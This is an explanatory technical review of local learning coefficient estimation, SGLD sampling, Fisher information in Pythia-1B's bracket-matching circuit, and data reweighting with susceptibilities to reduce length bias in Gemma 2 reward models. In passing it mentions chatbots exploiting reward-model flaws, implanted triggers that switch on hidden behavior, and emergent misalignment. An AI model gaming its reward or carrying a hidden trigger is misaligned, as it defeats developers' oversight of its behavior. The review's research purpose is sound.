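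The behavioral LLC can also be the larger one, as they expected. If a model outputs $\cos w$ and $\sin w$ on two inputs whose correct outputs are both 0, its squared-error training loss is the same for every $w$, so the LLC is 0. The behavioral loss rises quadratically as $w$ moves away from its original value, so its LLC is 1/2. For squared error, the two LLCs are guaranteed to agree if the model fits its labels exactly. Otherwise, either can be larger.

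*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the same KL divergence to define the neighborhood of a trained network. It estimates the volume of that neighborhood at a fixed tolerance, whereas an LLC describes how the volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) describe the behavioral loss as a form of self-distillation, in which the checkpoint acts as its own teacher. They count how many of the most sharply curved directions one must keep to recover a small network's performance. They also trained student networks of different widths to imitate a fixed teacher network, with each added neuron contributing 21 parameters. The number of directions needed grew by 10.8 per added neuron until the student was as wide as the teacher, and by 1.7 per neuron after that.

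### The task and the circuit

Ji and colleagues asked whether the parts of a model that matter most for a computation are also those whose weights the computation constrains most. They chose a task with a known algorithm. The model reads a string of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", and has to predict the next closing bracket, which must match the most recent unmatched opening one.

With four types of bracket, the final checkpoint's most probable token is the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually also legal. When only the four closing brackets are compared, the most probable one is correct 86% of the time.

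Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block that processes each position separately), giving 144 components. By removing and restoring components, Ji and colleagues identified 26 that form a circuit for matching brackets. To check it, they took eight early components and removed the directions that encode the stack of open brackets. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. They found the circuit without measuring loss geometry, so it provides an independent comparison.

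### LLC estimates and Fisher information

For each component, Ji and colleagues varied only that component's weights, as in Wang and colleagues' weight-refined LLC. They measured displacements relative to the typical weight size in each matrix and accepted only draws that barely changed the predictions. For example, the KL divergence had to stay below 0.02, and accuracy could change by at most two percentage points.

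Within this region the loss is almost perfectly quadratic, so the Fisher information almost entirely determines the estimate. When $\tau r^2$ (the inverse temperature times the squared sampling radius) is small, the estimate is $\tau r^2$ times the Fisher trace, which the study defines as half the sum of a component's curvatures. When $\tau r^2$ is larger, the estimate becomes a soft count of constrained directions.

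The next table shows what this means for a head with a Fisher trace of 0.05, a typical value at the final checkpoint. The last column gives rough estimates calculated from the study's median ratios at that checkpoint.

| $\tau r^2$ | Estimate relative to $\tau r^2$ times the Fisher trace | Approximate estimate for the head |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 29 |
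| 10,000 | 0.28 | 140 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 | 540 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 2,150 |

The estimate never levels off. As $\tau r^2$ rises from 10,000 to a million, each tenfold increase still multiplies the estimate by about four. Beyond a million, the growth speeds up again as more weakly curved directions start to contribute. The head has about 2.1 million weights, so its exact LLC could be anything up to about a million. None of these numbers is a good estimate of the exact LLC, and they can be meaningfully compared only at the same settings.

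The sampled estimate adds very little to the Fisher information here. At $\tau r^2=10{,}000$, the part of the loss beyond the quadratic approximation accounts for a median of 0.032% of the estimate. In a separate run at the final checkpoint with $\tau r^2=10$, the sampled estimates and the Fisher trace ranked the components almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.997. At such settings, one can compute the Fisher trace instead of sampling. Flatter directions could still matter at much smaller tolerances, so the exact LLC is not necessarily half the rank of the Fisher matrix.

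### Does the geometry follow causal effects?

To measure a component's causal effect, Ji and colleagues set its output to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They then tested whether this effect and the Fisher trace changed together between neighboring checkpoints, using a partial rank correlation that adjusted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of components, with a median of 0.51. The median was 0.56 for the 26 circuit components and 0.49 for the others. On a subset of 33 components, the result was 0.55 with both the original batch of strings and a new one.

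Much of this correlation comes from a trend shared across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's Fisher trace with the median causal effect of all the components, the correlation was still 0.50. When they paired it with the effect of a randomly chosen other component, the correlation was 0.26. For 82% of components, the Fisher trace had a higher correlation with the component's own effect than it typically had with another component's effect, so some of the signal is specific to the component. But a change in one component's Fisher trace is weak evidence about that component in particular.

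Two other measures are more specific to individual components. The soft count at $\tau r^2 = 1{,}000{,}000$ has a correlation of 0.40 with a component's own changes in effect and 0.13 with the median component's. Its correlation is lowest for the circuit components, at only 0.09, and these are the components a circuit monitor would most need it to track. Their effects seem to grow along directions that the data already constrain, which increases the curvature but hardly changes the count.

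The other measure, the gain Fisher, is the curvature of the loss as one scales a component's whole output up or down. Its correlation with the component's own changes in effect is 0.97, compared with 0.12 for the median component's changes. The close match is not very surprising, because scaling an output down slightly is a small version of setting it to zero. It is therefore weaker evidence about whether the geometry of the weights reveals what a component does.

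Ji and colleagues also examined what changes the Fisher trace, which is directly relevant to fine-tuning. Using a subset of 28 checkpoints, they built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from the next. On average, a component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the attributed change in its Fisher trace. Weights that affect its input accounted for 35%, and the remaining weights, mostly in later layers, accounted for 44%. Late in training the traces rose, although the changes in the components' own weights would typically have lowered them.

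Freezing the rest of the model during an estimate does not isolate changes in one component, because a head's estimate could rise after fine-tuning even if fine-tuning had left that head untouched. The hybrid method could separate the effects of changes in the head from those of changes elsewhere by putting the fine-tuned head into the base model and the base head into the fine-tuned model. But hybrids can themselves be poor models. Those built from checkpoints 6,000 steps apart had losses that differed by up to 0.2.

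Measuring one component at a time can also miss components that do the same job. At step 32,000, zeroing all eight first-layer heads together lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the effects of zeroing each head separately added up to only 0.08. Across training, changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not with changes in their joint effect (0.03).

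### Why ordinary SGLD failed

Ji and colleagues also ran ordinary SGLD on the cross-entropy loss at correct closing brackets, and found no setting where the samples stayed local and the loss still influenced them. The table shows 48 chains for each setting, from five single components and the full model at four checkpoints. The last column gives the full model's loss at the final checkpoint, where the trained weights have a loss of 1.38.

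| Setting | Median displacement, relative to weight size | Chains ending where predictions are preserved | Loss during sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sweep, $n\beta=1.77$ and $\gamma$ at most 0.1 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Standard, $n\beta=636$, $\gamma=100$, step size $10^{-5}$ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, step size $10^{-4}$ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Strong localization, $\gamma=10^6$ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

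In the original sweep, the noise in each update was about 100,000 times larger than the gradient term, so the chains were close to a random walk. The full model's loss of 10.56 is almost as bad as the 10.83 it would get by assigning equal probability to all 50,304 tokens.

The standard settings failed in a different way. The gradient was strong enough to train the model on the sampled brackets, so the loss fell below its starting value and most estimates were negative. At $n\beta=636$ and the smaller step size, the median estimate was −172. As in the two-parameter model, the trained weights were not a minimum of this loss.

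With very strong localization, every chain stayed in a region where the model's predictions were preserved. But the draws then came almost entirely from the Gaussian around the trained weights and hardly depended on the loss. An estimate from such draws is essentially the average curvature multiplied by a factor that the sampler settings determine.

Longer runs would not solve the problem at $\gamma=100$. Even a perfect sampler would let a completely flat direction spread out with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, compared with a typical weight size of about 0.024 implied by the study's figures. Moving millions of weights that far at once can change the predictions completely, even though moving one may do little harm. Ji and colleagues also tried raising the inverse temperature with samplers that correct for step-size errors, but the runs that failed their convergence checks were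 mostly at the highest inverse temperatures. They therefore used the Fisher information for their estimates at large $\tau r^2$, which sampling confirmed only up to $\tau r^2=10{,}000$.

These results give good reason to doubt that published LLC estimates for billion-parameter models describe the region close to the trained weights, but they don't show that every such estimate is wrong. *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which Ji and colleagues cite as covering Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, uses preconditioned SGLD, whereas these tests used plain SGLD with 160 updates on one artificial task. Hitchcock and Hoogland's exact benchmarks stop at about 100 million parameters, so they can't show whether estimates for larger models are accurate. Anyone reporting an estimate at this scale should at least say how far the sampled weights were from the trained weights and how much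 the predictions changed, and should run a control chain without the loss gradient.

A non-local estimate can rise after fine-tuning simply because the model has improved. In the original sweep, the full-model estimates had a correlation of about 0.99 with the negative of the loss at the trained weights. The sampler damaged every checkpoint so badly that a lower starting loss meant a larger gap between the starting and sampled losses. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's loss on the fine-tuning data from 2 to 1, but sampling raises that loss to 10 for both the base and fine-tuned models. At $n\beta=1.77$, the estimate would rise from 14.2 to 15.9 even if the local geometry hadn't changed.

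The own-prediction loss removes this effect because its starting value is always zero, but it doesn't keep the sampler local. It also removes negative estimates, which are a useful warning sign, so a chain that has moved far from its starting point still returns a plausible positive number.

Non-local estimates may still be useful for other purposes. In the Pythia sweep, they tracked the development of a representation of the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket better than causal effects did. This held for levels across training, but hardly at all for changes between neighboring checkpoints.

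### Brackets in natural text

Ji and colleagues repeated the final-checkpoint measurements on closing brackets in natural text. Between the two datasets, the rank correlation was 0.61 for the components' LLC estimates and 0.67 for their causal effects. Components that matter for one dataset therefore tend to matter for the other, but there are many exceptions.

The rank correlation between a component's LLC estimate and its causal effect was 0.64 on the synthetic strings but only 0.16 on natural text, where it was slightly negative for attention heads alone. The natural dataset had only 177 closing brackets to score, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one, and the circuit came from synthetic strings.

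The weakness depends partly on how one measures distance between weights. When Ji and colleagues sampled every weight with the same absolute spread, instead of a spread relative to its matrix, the correlation was 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. This change also made the perturbations smaller overall, so its effect can't be fully separated from the effect of their size. Still, results from different datasets are hard to interpret unless they use the same units.

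The same components can contribute differently on the two datasets. Replacing the first-layer heads' outputs with the average output at each position lowered the preference for the correct bracket by 3.9% on synthetic strings and 12.8% on natural text. The model therefore depended more on passage-specific information from these heads on natural text.

The exact LLC of the own-prediction loss is the same on two datasets if every input's probability under one is within a fixed factor of its probability under the other. Containing the same kind of task is not enough to guarantee this. Bracket strings and ordinary prose share few exact inputs, so their LLCs may differ, and the same applies to web text and a narrow fine-tuning set.

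The two datasets agreed more closely in the SGLD sweep, where their rankings of components had a median correlation of 0.89 over 12 checkpoints. But the SGLD chains had moved the weights so far that the rankings may partly reflect the sizes of the weights, which don't depend on the data. High agreement between datasets is therefore not evidence that the estimates are accurate.

The choice of which predictions to compare can affect the estimate as much as the choice of text. For a sample of 18 components, Ji and colleagues replaced the full set of next-token probabilities with the relative probabilities of the four closing brackets. The typical estimate fell by about a third on synthetic strings but by a factor of about 1,700 on natural text. In the latter case, almost all of the measured constraint concerned how likely a closing bracket was compared with other tokens, rather than which closing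 bracket to choose. The same question of what to compare would arise with a fine-tuning set of yes-or-no questions, where one could use the probabilities of the whole vocabulary or only those of the two answers.

### Scoring some tokens but dividing by all of them

The SGLD sweep scored only closing brackets but divided the total loss by the number of all predicted tokens. Closing brackets made up 33.7% of predicted tokens in the synthetic strings with four bracket types, so the loss was about a third of the average over closing brackets, and $n\beta=1.77$ had the same effect as 0.60 would have had with that average. On text where closing brackets are 1% of predicted tokens, the same setting would act like 0.018. Scaling the loss by the same factor for every component leaves the exact LLC unchanged and may preserve the ranking of components, but it can greatly change the size of the estimate.

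The same problem can easily arise with fine-tuning data. Developers often mask the prompts, so only response tokens count towards the loss. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 10 when averaged over response tokens, and the sampler uses $n\beta=100$ and $\gamma=100$. If the code divides by the total number of tokens, a perfect sampler gives the following results.

| Share of tokens in the response | Curvature of the computed loss | Estimate | Exact LLC |
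|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0.455 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.417 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.5 |

Lengthening the prompt from 100 to 900 tokens before a 100-token response would lower the estimate from 0.417 to 0.250, even if the model's predictions for the response stayed the same. Someone comparing this dataset with web text, where every token is counted, could wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning data constrain the model less.

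Masking can also hide the fact that the weights aren't at a minimum. In the earlier one-dimensional example with the trained weight displaced by 0.2, the estimate was −1.5, which is clearly invalid. If only 10% of the tokens are scored and the code divides the loss by the total number of tokens, the estimate becomes 0.26, which looks ordinary. Dividing by the number of scored tokens avoids both errors. If the software doesn't allow that, one can divide $n\beta$ by the share of scored tokens instead.

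## Reward models fine-tuned from Gemma 2 and their response to small changes in the data

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) sampled weights around a language model after fine-tuning, whereas the Pythia checkpoints all come from pretraining and Munn and Wei ran their sampler on image classifiers before fine-tuning them. Wang, Donoway and Murfet ran the sampler on the fine-tuning data, measured how averages over nearby weights would respond to slightly more of each training example, and used the results to change the training data. They didn't estimate an LLC.

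### Reward models and their preference for long answers

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use it to train chatbots, so a chatbot can learn to exploit any flaw in it. To build one, they take an existing language model and fine-tune it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label for the preferred one. If the model gives the preferred response a reward of $r^+$ and the other $r^-$, the loss on that pair is

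$$\ell = \log\left(1+e^{-(r^+-r^-)}\right).$$

This is 0.69 when the rewards are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower.

The main reward model started from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open model that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained it for one pass over Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public collection of 77,012 pairs of responses from seven sources. They later excluded 2,504 pairs in which truncation had made the two responses identical, leaving 74,508.

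The researchers wanted to reduce the model's preference for long and heavily formatted responses. According to earlier work, the longer response is the preferred one 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets, and reward models turn this mild tendency into a strong one. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts about chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each correct and incorrect answer comes in a short version, a long plain one and a long one with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the incorrect answer in Normal ones, and the less elaborate style in Hard ones. The reward model chose correctly in 87.6% of Easy comparisons, 70.6% of Normal ones and 42.4% of Hard ones, the last of which is worse than chance.

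### A derivative in place of a choice between datasets

So far, changing the data has meant replacing one evaluation distribution with another. A susceptibility instead keeps the sampling loss $L$ on one distribution and asks what happens when a small share $h$ of other data, with loss $L'$, enters the mixture. One also chooses some function of the weights, $A(w)$, called the observable. If $\langle A\rangle_h$ is its average over weights sampled with the loss $(1-h)L+hL'$, the susceptibility is

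$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle A\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\left[A,\;L'-L\right].$$

The covariance is over draws from the original sampler. Baker and colleagues prove this equality, which holds because adding the share $h$ multiplies the relative probability of each draw by $e^{-n\beta h(L'-L)}$, so draws that fit the new data better get more weight. If $A$ tends to be low on those draws, its average falls. One set of draws is therefore enough to test any number of candidate datasets.

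Suppose that a reward model has one weight $w$, the extra reward it gives to longer responses, and that the losses are squared for simplicity. The training loss is $(w-1)^2$, so training ends at $w=1$. The new data favor short responses and have the loss $(w+1)^2$. The observable is $w^2$, the loss on a test where length should not matter. With $n\beta=50$ and no localization, the draws have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01. The difference between the new and training losses is $4w$, and its covariance with the observable is $4\times2\times0.01=0.08$, so $\chi=-0.08$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives a slope of −4, so replacing 1% of the data should lower the average test loss by about 0.04.

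| Share of new data | Predicted change in test loss | Actual change | LLC estimate at $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.040 | −0.0396 | 0.48 |
| 10% | −0.40 | −0.36 | −1.5 |
| 50% | −2.0 | −1.0 | −49.5 |

The loss on the new data has a slope of 4 at the trained weight, so the LLC on those data doesn't exist there. The susceptibility does exist, and in this example it comes from the slope. The last column gives the LLC estimate on the mixture. The error in that estimate grows with the square of the new data's share, so it doesn't affect the derivative at a share of zero. The main advantage of a susceptibility for a fine-tuned model is that it can be used with data whose loss the weights don't minimize, provided the share of those data is small.

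The predicted response still depends on localization. In the same example, setting $\gamma=100$ halves both the variance of the draws and the predicted response. Susceptibilities, like LLC estimates, are therefore comparable only when they are computed with the same sampler settings.

### How susceptibilities relate to refined LLCs

Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility of a component's loss as a kind of rate of change of its LLC. The two are related but not identical. If the evaluation distribution shifts, the sampler's draws change, but so does the loss that the estimator averages over them. Writing $\Delta L=L'-L$ and $\chi_L$ for the susceptibility of the original loss $L$, the LLC estimate on the mixture changes at the rate

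$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dh}\Big|_{h=0} = n\beta\left[\langle\Delta L\rangle-\Delta L(w^*)\right]+(n\beta)^2\chi_L .$$

The susceptibility gives only the second term, and it can have the opposite sign to the total. Suppose both datasets have their minimum at $w=0$, with losses $w^2/2$ and $3w^2/2$, and that $n\beta=\gamma=100$. The first term is 0.5 and the second is −0.25, so the LLC estimate rises at a rate of 0.25 while the susceptibility is negative. The new data constrain the weight more tightly, which raises the estimate on the mixture but also keeps the draws closer to zero, lowering the average of the original loss.

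Both are derivatives of an estimate at finite settings. The exact LLC in this example is 1/2 for every share, so its derivative is zero. In the two-parameter model, the exact LLC jumps at a share of zero, so it has no derivative there.

The same formulas apply when only some weights can vary. For a single attention head, however, the estimator that Baker and colleagues used takes the observable from draws in which only the head varies, but one of the averages of $\Delta L$ from draws in which the whole model varies. That average is the same for every head, which may partly explain why the heads in their experiment responded so similarly.

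They also mixed in only 10% of each new dataset, because the trained weights might not minimize the loss on all of it. The covariance is proportional to the amount of new data, so this precaution does little more than divide it by ten. In their check, averaged susceptibilities for single tokens were 9.8 times as large as those for the 10% mixtures.

The distribution for the sampling loss still has to be chosen. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) explicitly follow the data-refined LLC in sampling on distributions other than the training distribution. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer from scratch, rather than fine-tuning one, on random grids in which occupied sites form a connected path from bottom to top. The training data mixed grids of many densities, but they sampled using one density at a time.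 When they counted the loss at every site, the susceptibility changed sign near the average training density. When they counted only sites that had to be occupied for a path to exist, the susceptibility was positive at every density and highest for sparse grids. They predicted that sparse grids would teach the model about paths faster, and retraining confirmed this. However, the trained weights may not minimize the sampling loss at a single density.

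### The data and settings for the 9B model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet avoided that change of distribution by sampling on the data used for fine-tuning:

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Sampling loss | Preference loss on the Skywork pairs |
| Probes (data to add or remove) | Each of the 74,508 Skywork pairs separately |
| Observables | Average preference losses on groups of RM-Bench comparisons |
| Weights that vary | Presumably all, since the paper mentions no restriction |
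| Sampler | SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, step size $10^{-7}$, batches of 16 |
| Inverse temperature and localization | $n\beta=300$, $\gamma=50{,}000$ |
| Draws | Four chains of 100, with 30 steps between draws |

The calculation uses neither the pretraining data nor Google's instruction-tuning data. Both affect the result only through the weights from which reward training started. The usual pretraining loss may not be defined for a reward model, because developers typically replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that returns a reward. Measuring a pretraining loss would require putting the original output layer back and checking that it still works with the fine-tuned weights.

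The localization is strong. A direction needs a curvature of about 167 before the loss constrains the draws as much as the localization does. In flatter directions, the draws mostly follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.0045. Such draws told Ji and colleagues little about the LLC of Pythia-1B, but a covariance between two losses can still be informative. If both losses are nearly linear across the sampled region, it becomes

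$$\mathrm{Cov}[A,\ell] \approx \frac{\nabla A\cdot\nabla \ell}{\gamma}.$$

A training pair then helps on the benchmark to the extent that its gradient points in the same direction as the benchmark's. It is unclear how much the sampler adds to this comparison, which takes much less compute than sampling. Wang, Donoway and Murfet report using about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200 chips to compute the susceptibilities.

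The estimates for single pairs are probably also noisy. Even if the 400 draws were independent, two unrelated losses would typically show a correlation of about ±0.05 by chance. Averages over thousands of similar pairs should be more reliable than the value for a single pair.

### Turning susceptibilities into training weights

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, had proposed running the calculation in reverse, by specifying the desired change in the observables and finding the smallest change in the data that should produce it. They tested this method, which they called patterning, on small models that were not fine-tuned. In a 3-million-parameter language model, giving more weight to selected tokens sped up the formation of the induction circuit, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

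In their second experiment, Wang and Murfet used the LLC directly. Small transformers could classify strings of brackets with either of two algorithms, both perfectly accurate on the training data. Wang and Murfet changed the data to raise the LLC estimate of the unwanted solution, and more models then learned the other one. They attribute this to Bayesian learning favoring solutions with a lower LLC. But if both solutions minimize the loss on every training example, reweighting the examples with positive weights doesn't change either solution's exact LLC, as with mixtures, though it can change the estimates. Adding new kinds of examples could change the exact LLCs too.

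For the reward model, the training weight of pair $j$ is

$$\rho_j = 1+\alpha\left(\hat\chi^{\dagger}d\mu\right)_j .$$

Here $\hat\chi$ is the table of susceptibilities, with a row for each observable and a column for each pair, $d\mu$ is the list of desired changes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reweighting. The pseudo-inverse, written $\dagger$, gives the smallest reweighting that should achieve the target. With a single observable, the term in parentheses is the pair's susceptibility times the target, divided by the sum of all squared susceptibilities. For example, with a target of −1, this term is 2.5, 0 and −2.5 for three pairs with susceptibilities of −0.2, 0 and 0.2. With $\alpha=0.2$, their weights would be 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

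Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried two targets. The coarse target raises the Easy loss and lowers the Hard and Normal losses, in the proportions 2, −2 and −1. The fine target has 15 observables, three for each of five domains, with safety split into requests the model should refuse and harmless ones it should answer. It raises the Easy loss and lowers the Hard loss in each domain, and leaves the Normal loss unchanged.

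The weights were negative for 5.3% of pairs under the coarse target and 18.1% under the fine one. For these pairs, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses and used the absolute value of the weight. As they point out, this is not equivalent to using a negative weight. The swap multiplies the intended gradient by $e^{r^+-r^-}$, which is 7.4 if the model scores the originally preferred response 2 higher than the rejected one, but only 0.14 if it scores it 2 lower. The swap thus has the strongest effect on pairs where the model was most confident in the original label.

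The changes also went far beyond the range in which a linear prediction should hold. Taken literally, the coarse target predicts that the Hard loss will fall by 2, which is possible only if it starts above 2, since a loss can't be negative. Wang, Donoway and Murfet accept this. They used the theory only for the direction of the change and chose its size by trial and error.

### Effects on bias and accuracy

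They then trained new reward models on the reweighted pairs. They computed the weights once, on Gemma 2 9B, and reused them for instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with ordinary training, in percentage points, averaged over five random seeds. They did not use the RewardBench 2 benchmark to calculate the susceptibilities.

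| Model | Target | Easy | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Coarse | −14.0 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fine | −5.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Coarse | −17.7 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fine | −9.3 | +8.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Coarse | −16.0 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Fine | −1.1 | +6.7 | +2.1 | −4.0 |
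| Llama 3.1 8B | Coarse | −2.1 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine | −3.9 | +1.9 | −1.4 | −4.8 |

On Gemma 2 9B, the coarse target cut the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy from 45 points to 17. The standard error of the gain on Hard is 1.2 points, so chance can't explain it. But the model didn't become better at judging content. Accuracy on Normal comparisons, where style gives no clue, fell by 1.5 points, and the gain on Hard came with an almost equal loss on Easy. Reducing a fixed bonus for elaborate style would have roughly this effect. Hard accuracy rose by 36 points on chat but by only 0.3 on code.

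The largest side effect was on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. Easy accuracy on these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2% under the coarse target. Wang, Donoway and Murfet looked for similar training pairs and found 2,112 in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% of them had swapped labels. Restoring only these pairs' weights to 1 raised the accuracy to 83.0% without reducing the gain on Hard comparisons. The fine target avoided most of the damage without this correction, reaching 94.6%.

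This is some of the study's best evidence that the weights contain usable information about particular kinds of training data. The susceptibilities also mostly had the expected signs for OffsetBias, a part of the Skywork data built to counter stylistic bias. In every domain except code, more OffsetBias data should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss.

### Weak points in the comparisons

The observables are losses on RM-Bench, and the main results are accuracies on the same comparisons. Wang, Donoway and Murfet also looked at RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets and their strength, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. RewardBench 2 accuracy fell in every row of the table, though the drop was within the margin of error for Llama under the coarse target.

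They compared their results with SteerRM, a method that suppresses internal features associated with formatting while the reward model runs, without retraining it. Its best published gains on Hard are 10.3 points in its main configuration and 13.2 points when it uses RM-Bench samples to find the features. Those results come from other reward models, so they don't show which method would work better on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama-based models, SteerRM gained 9.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the transferred weights.

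A second baseline tested whether response length alone could explain the effect. It gave pairs less weight the longer the preferred response was relative to the rejected one. In a single run, Hard accuracy rose by 30 points to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 9.4 points. The baseline overcorrected badly, but Wang, Donoway and Murfet acknowledge that they didn't tune its strength, so a gentler version might do much better. The coarse weights correlated at only −0.23 with the difference in length, so a linear relationship with length accounts for about 5% of their variance.

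The study does not report a comparison with weights from ordinary gradients, so it is unclear whether the sampler is worth the computation it takes. It also does not report results with the weights shuffled among the pairs, which would show how much of the change comes simply from uneven weights and swapped labels.

### Information about the data or about fine-tuning

The experiments indicate that sampling around a fine-tuned model, with the loss computed only on its fine-tuning data, can identify training pairs that push the model towards or away from a chosen behavior. This doesn't require the sampled region to give an accurate LLC, so the result is not evidence that LLC estimates at this scale are accurate.

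Successful steering does not show whether reward training created the bias or strengthened one that Gemma already had. Pretraining or instruction tuning may have produced representations of length and formatting that made the bias easy to learn. The susceptibilities would reflect all of this training, because they describe the final weights. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did not measure susceptibilities before reward training, and they changed only the preference data.

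Weights computed on the 9B model worked about as well on the 2B and 27B models, which makes it even harder to interpret the weights as a description of what fine-tuning did to one network. Much of what they capture probably comes from the preference data and from a way of learning from that data that Gemma models share. The effect was much weaker on Llama, which suggests that the starting model matters too.

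Retraining also tests the susceptibilities only indirectly, because they describe weights near the finished reward model. Each new model started again from its instruction-tuned release and may have ended up far from those weights. A more direct test would continue training the finished model on slightly reweighted data and compare the predicted and actual changes in benchmark loss. To find out what fine-tuning contributed, one could fit a reward layer to the instruction-tuned model while keeping its other weights fixed, then compute susceptibilities for the same pairs and observables before and after training the rest of the network.

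## Comparing a base language model with its fine-tuned version

No published study seems to have compared a language model's LLCs before and after fine-tuning to find out what the fine-tuning did. The missing comparisons include those for instruction tuning, implanted triggers that switch on hidden behavior, and emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful answers starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

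The closest work, *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026), studies the learning coefficient of low-rank adapters (LoRA), the small add-on matrices that developers often use to fine-tune large models. Its experiments cover small networks adapted to rotated digits and a pretrained transformer, but its theory covers only the adapter on its fine-tuning data and does not compare the fine-tuned model with the base model. Timaeus, a research organization that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, reported in its review of 2024 that it had scaled LLC estimation to models with billions of parameters. It planned to predict how vulnerable models are to malicious fine-tuning and implanted triggers. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the evidence for the LLC is still largely retrospective, because researchers detect changes after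 training and match them to events they already know about.

What follows is therefore a proposed design, and all the LLC values for language models in it are invented. The example is the customer-service model from the beginning, now fine-tuned on its two thousand dialogues with LoRA. For each adapted weight matrix, LoRA freezes the pretrained values $W_{\text{pre}}$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model uses

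$$W = W_{\text{pre}} + BA .$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns of $B$ and of rows of $A$. Here it is 8.

### Six combinations of weights and data

Two sets of weights and three kinds of data give six possible LLCs:

| Weights | Data | What the LLC would measure | Can the weights be a minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Pretraining | How tightly web text constrains the model trained on it | Approximately, if pretraining converged |
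| Base | Fine-tuning | How tightly the dialogues constrain a model not yet trained on them | Usually not, because fine-tuning starts by following the slope of this loss |
| Base | Mixed | How tightly both together constrain the starting point | Usually not, though a small share of dialogues causes only a small slope |
| Fine-tuned | Pretraining | How tightly web text still constrains the model | Only if fine-tuning left almost no slope in the pretraining loss |
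| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuning | How tightly the dialogues constrain the model trained on them | Yes, along the directions that training could change, if it converged without overfitting |
| Fine-tuned | Mixed | How tightly old and new data together constrain the model | Yes after converged replay in the same proportions; otherwise only near a shared minimum |

A base model and its fine-tuned version should be compared on the same data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* recommends a fixed loss function for comparing models trained with different settings, and the same reasoning applies here.

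Evaluating the base model on fine-tuning data is the hardest case, although the model may be closer to a minimum if its pretraining data included similar dialogues. Using the own-prediction loss would make all six values well defined, but they would no longer depend on the correct answers.

### Subtracting one change from the other

Suppose the estimates came out as follows:

| | Pretraining data | Fine-tuning data |
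|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 | 40 |
| Fine-tuned | 98 | 55 |
| Change | −2 | +15 |

Fine-tuning raised the estimate on the dialogues by 15. Measuring each model on the data it was last trained on instead gives 55 − 100 = −45, as if fine-tuning had made the model much simpler. This difference is negative because the dialogues constrain the weights much less than web text does, which was already true of the base model.

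The −45 combines a change of data with a change of weights. If we switch the data first, the base estimate falls by 60, and fine-tuning then raises it by 15. If we fine-tune first, the estimate falls by 2, and switching the data then lowers it by another 43. The effect of fine-tuning therefore depends on the order of the changes, and no single number in the table measures it.

The difference between the two changes, 15 − (−2) = 17, is the same whichever way it is calculated. It measures how much more fine-tuning raised the estimate on the dialogues than on web text. This difference of differences removes any shift that adds the same amount to both columns, but not one that multiplies both by the same factor. If every estimate rose by 10%, the web text estimate would rise by 10 and the dialogue estimate by 4, giving a difference of −6 even though the change wasn't specific to the dialogues.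 The two separate changes are therefore worth reporting alongside the 17.

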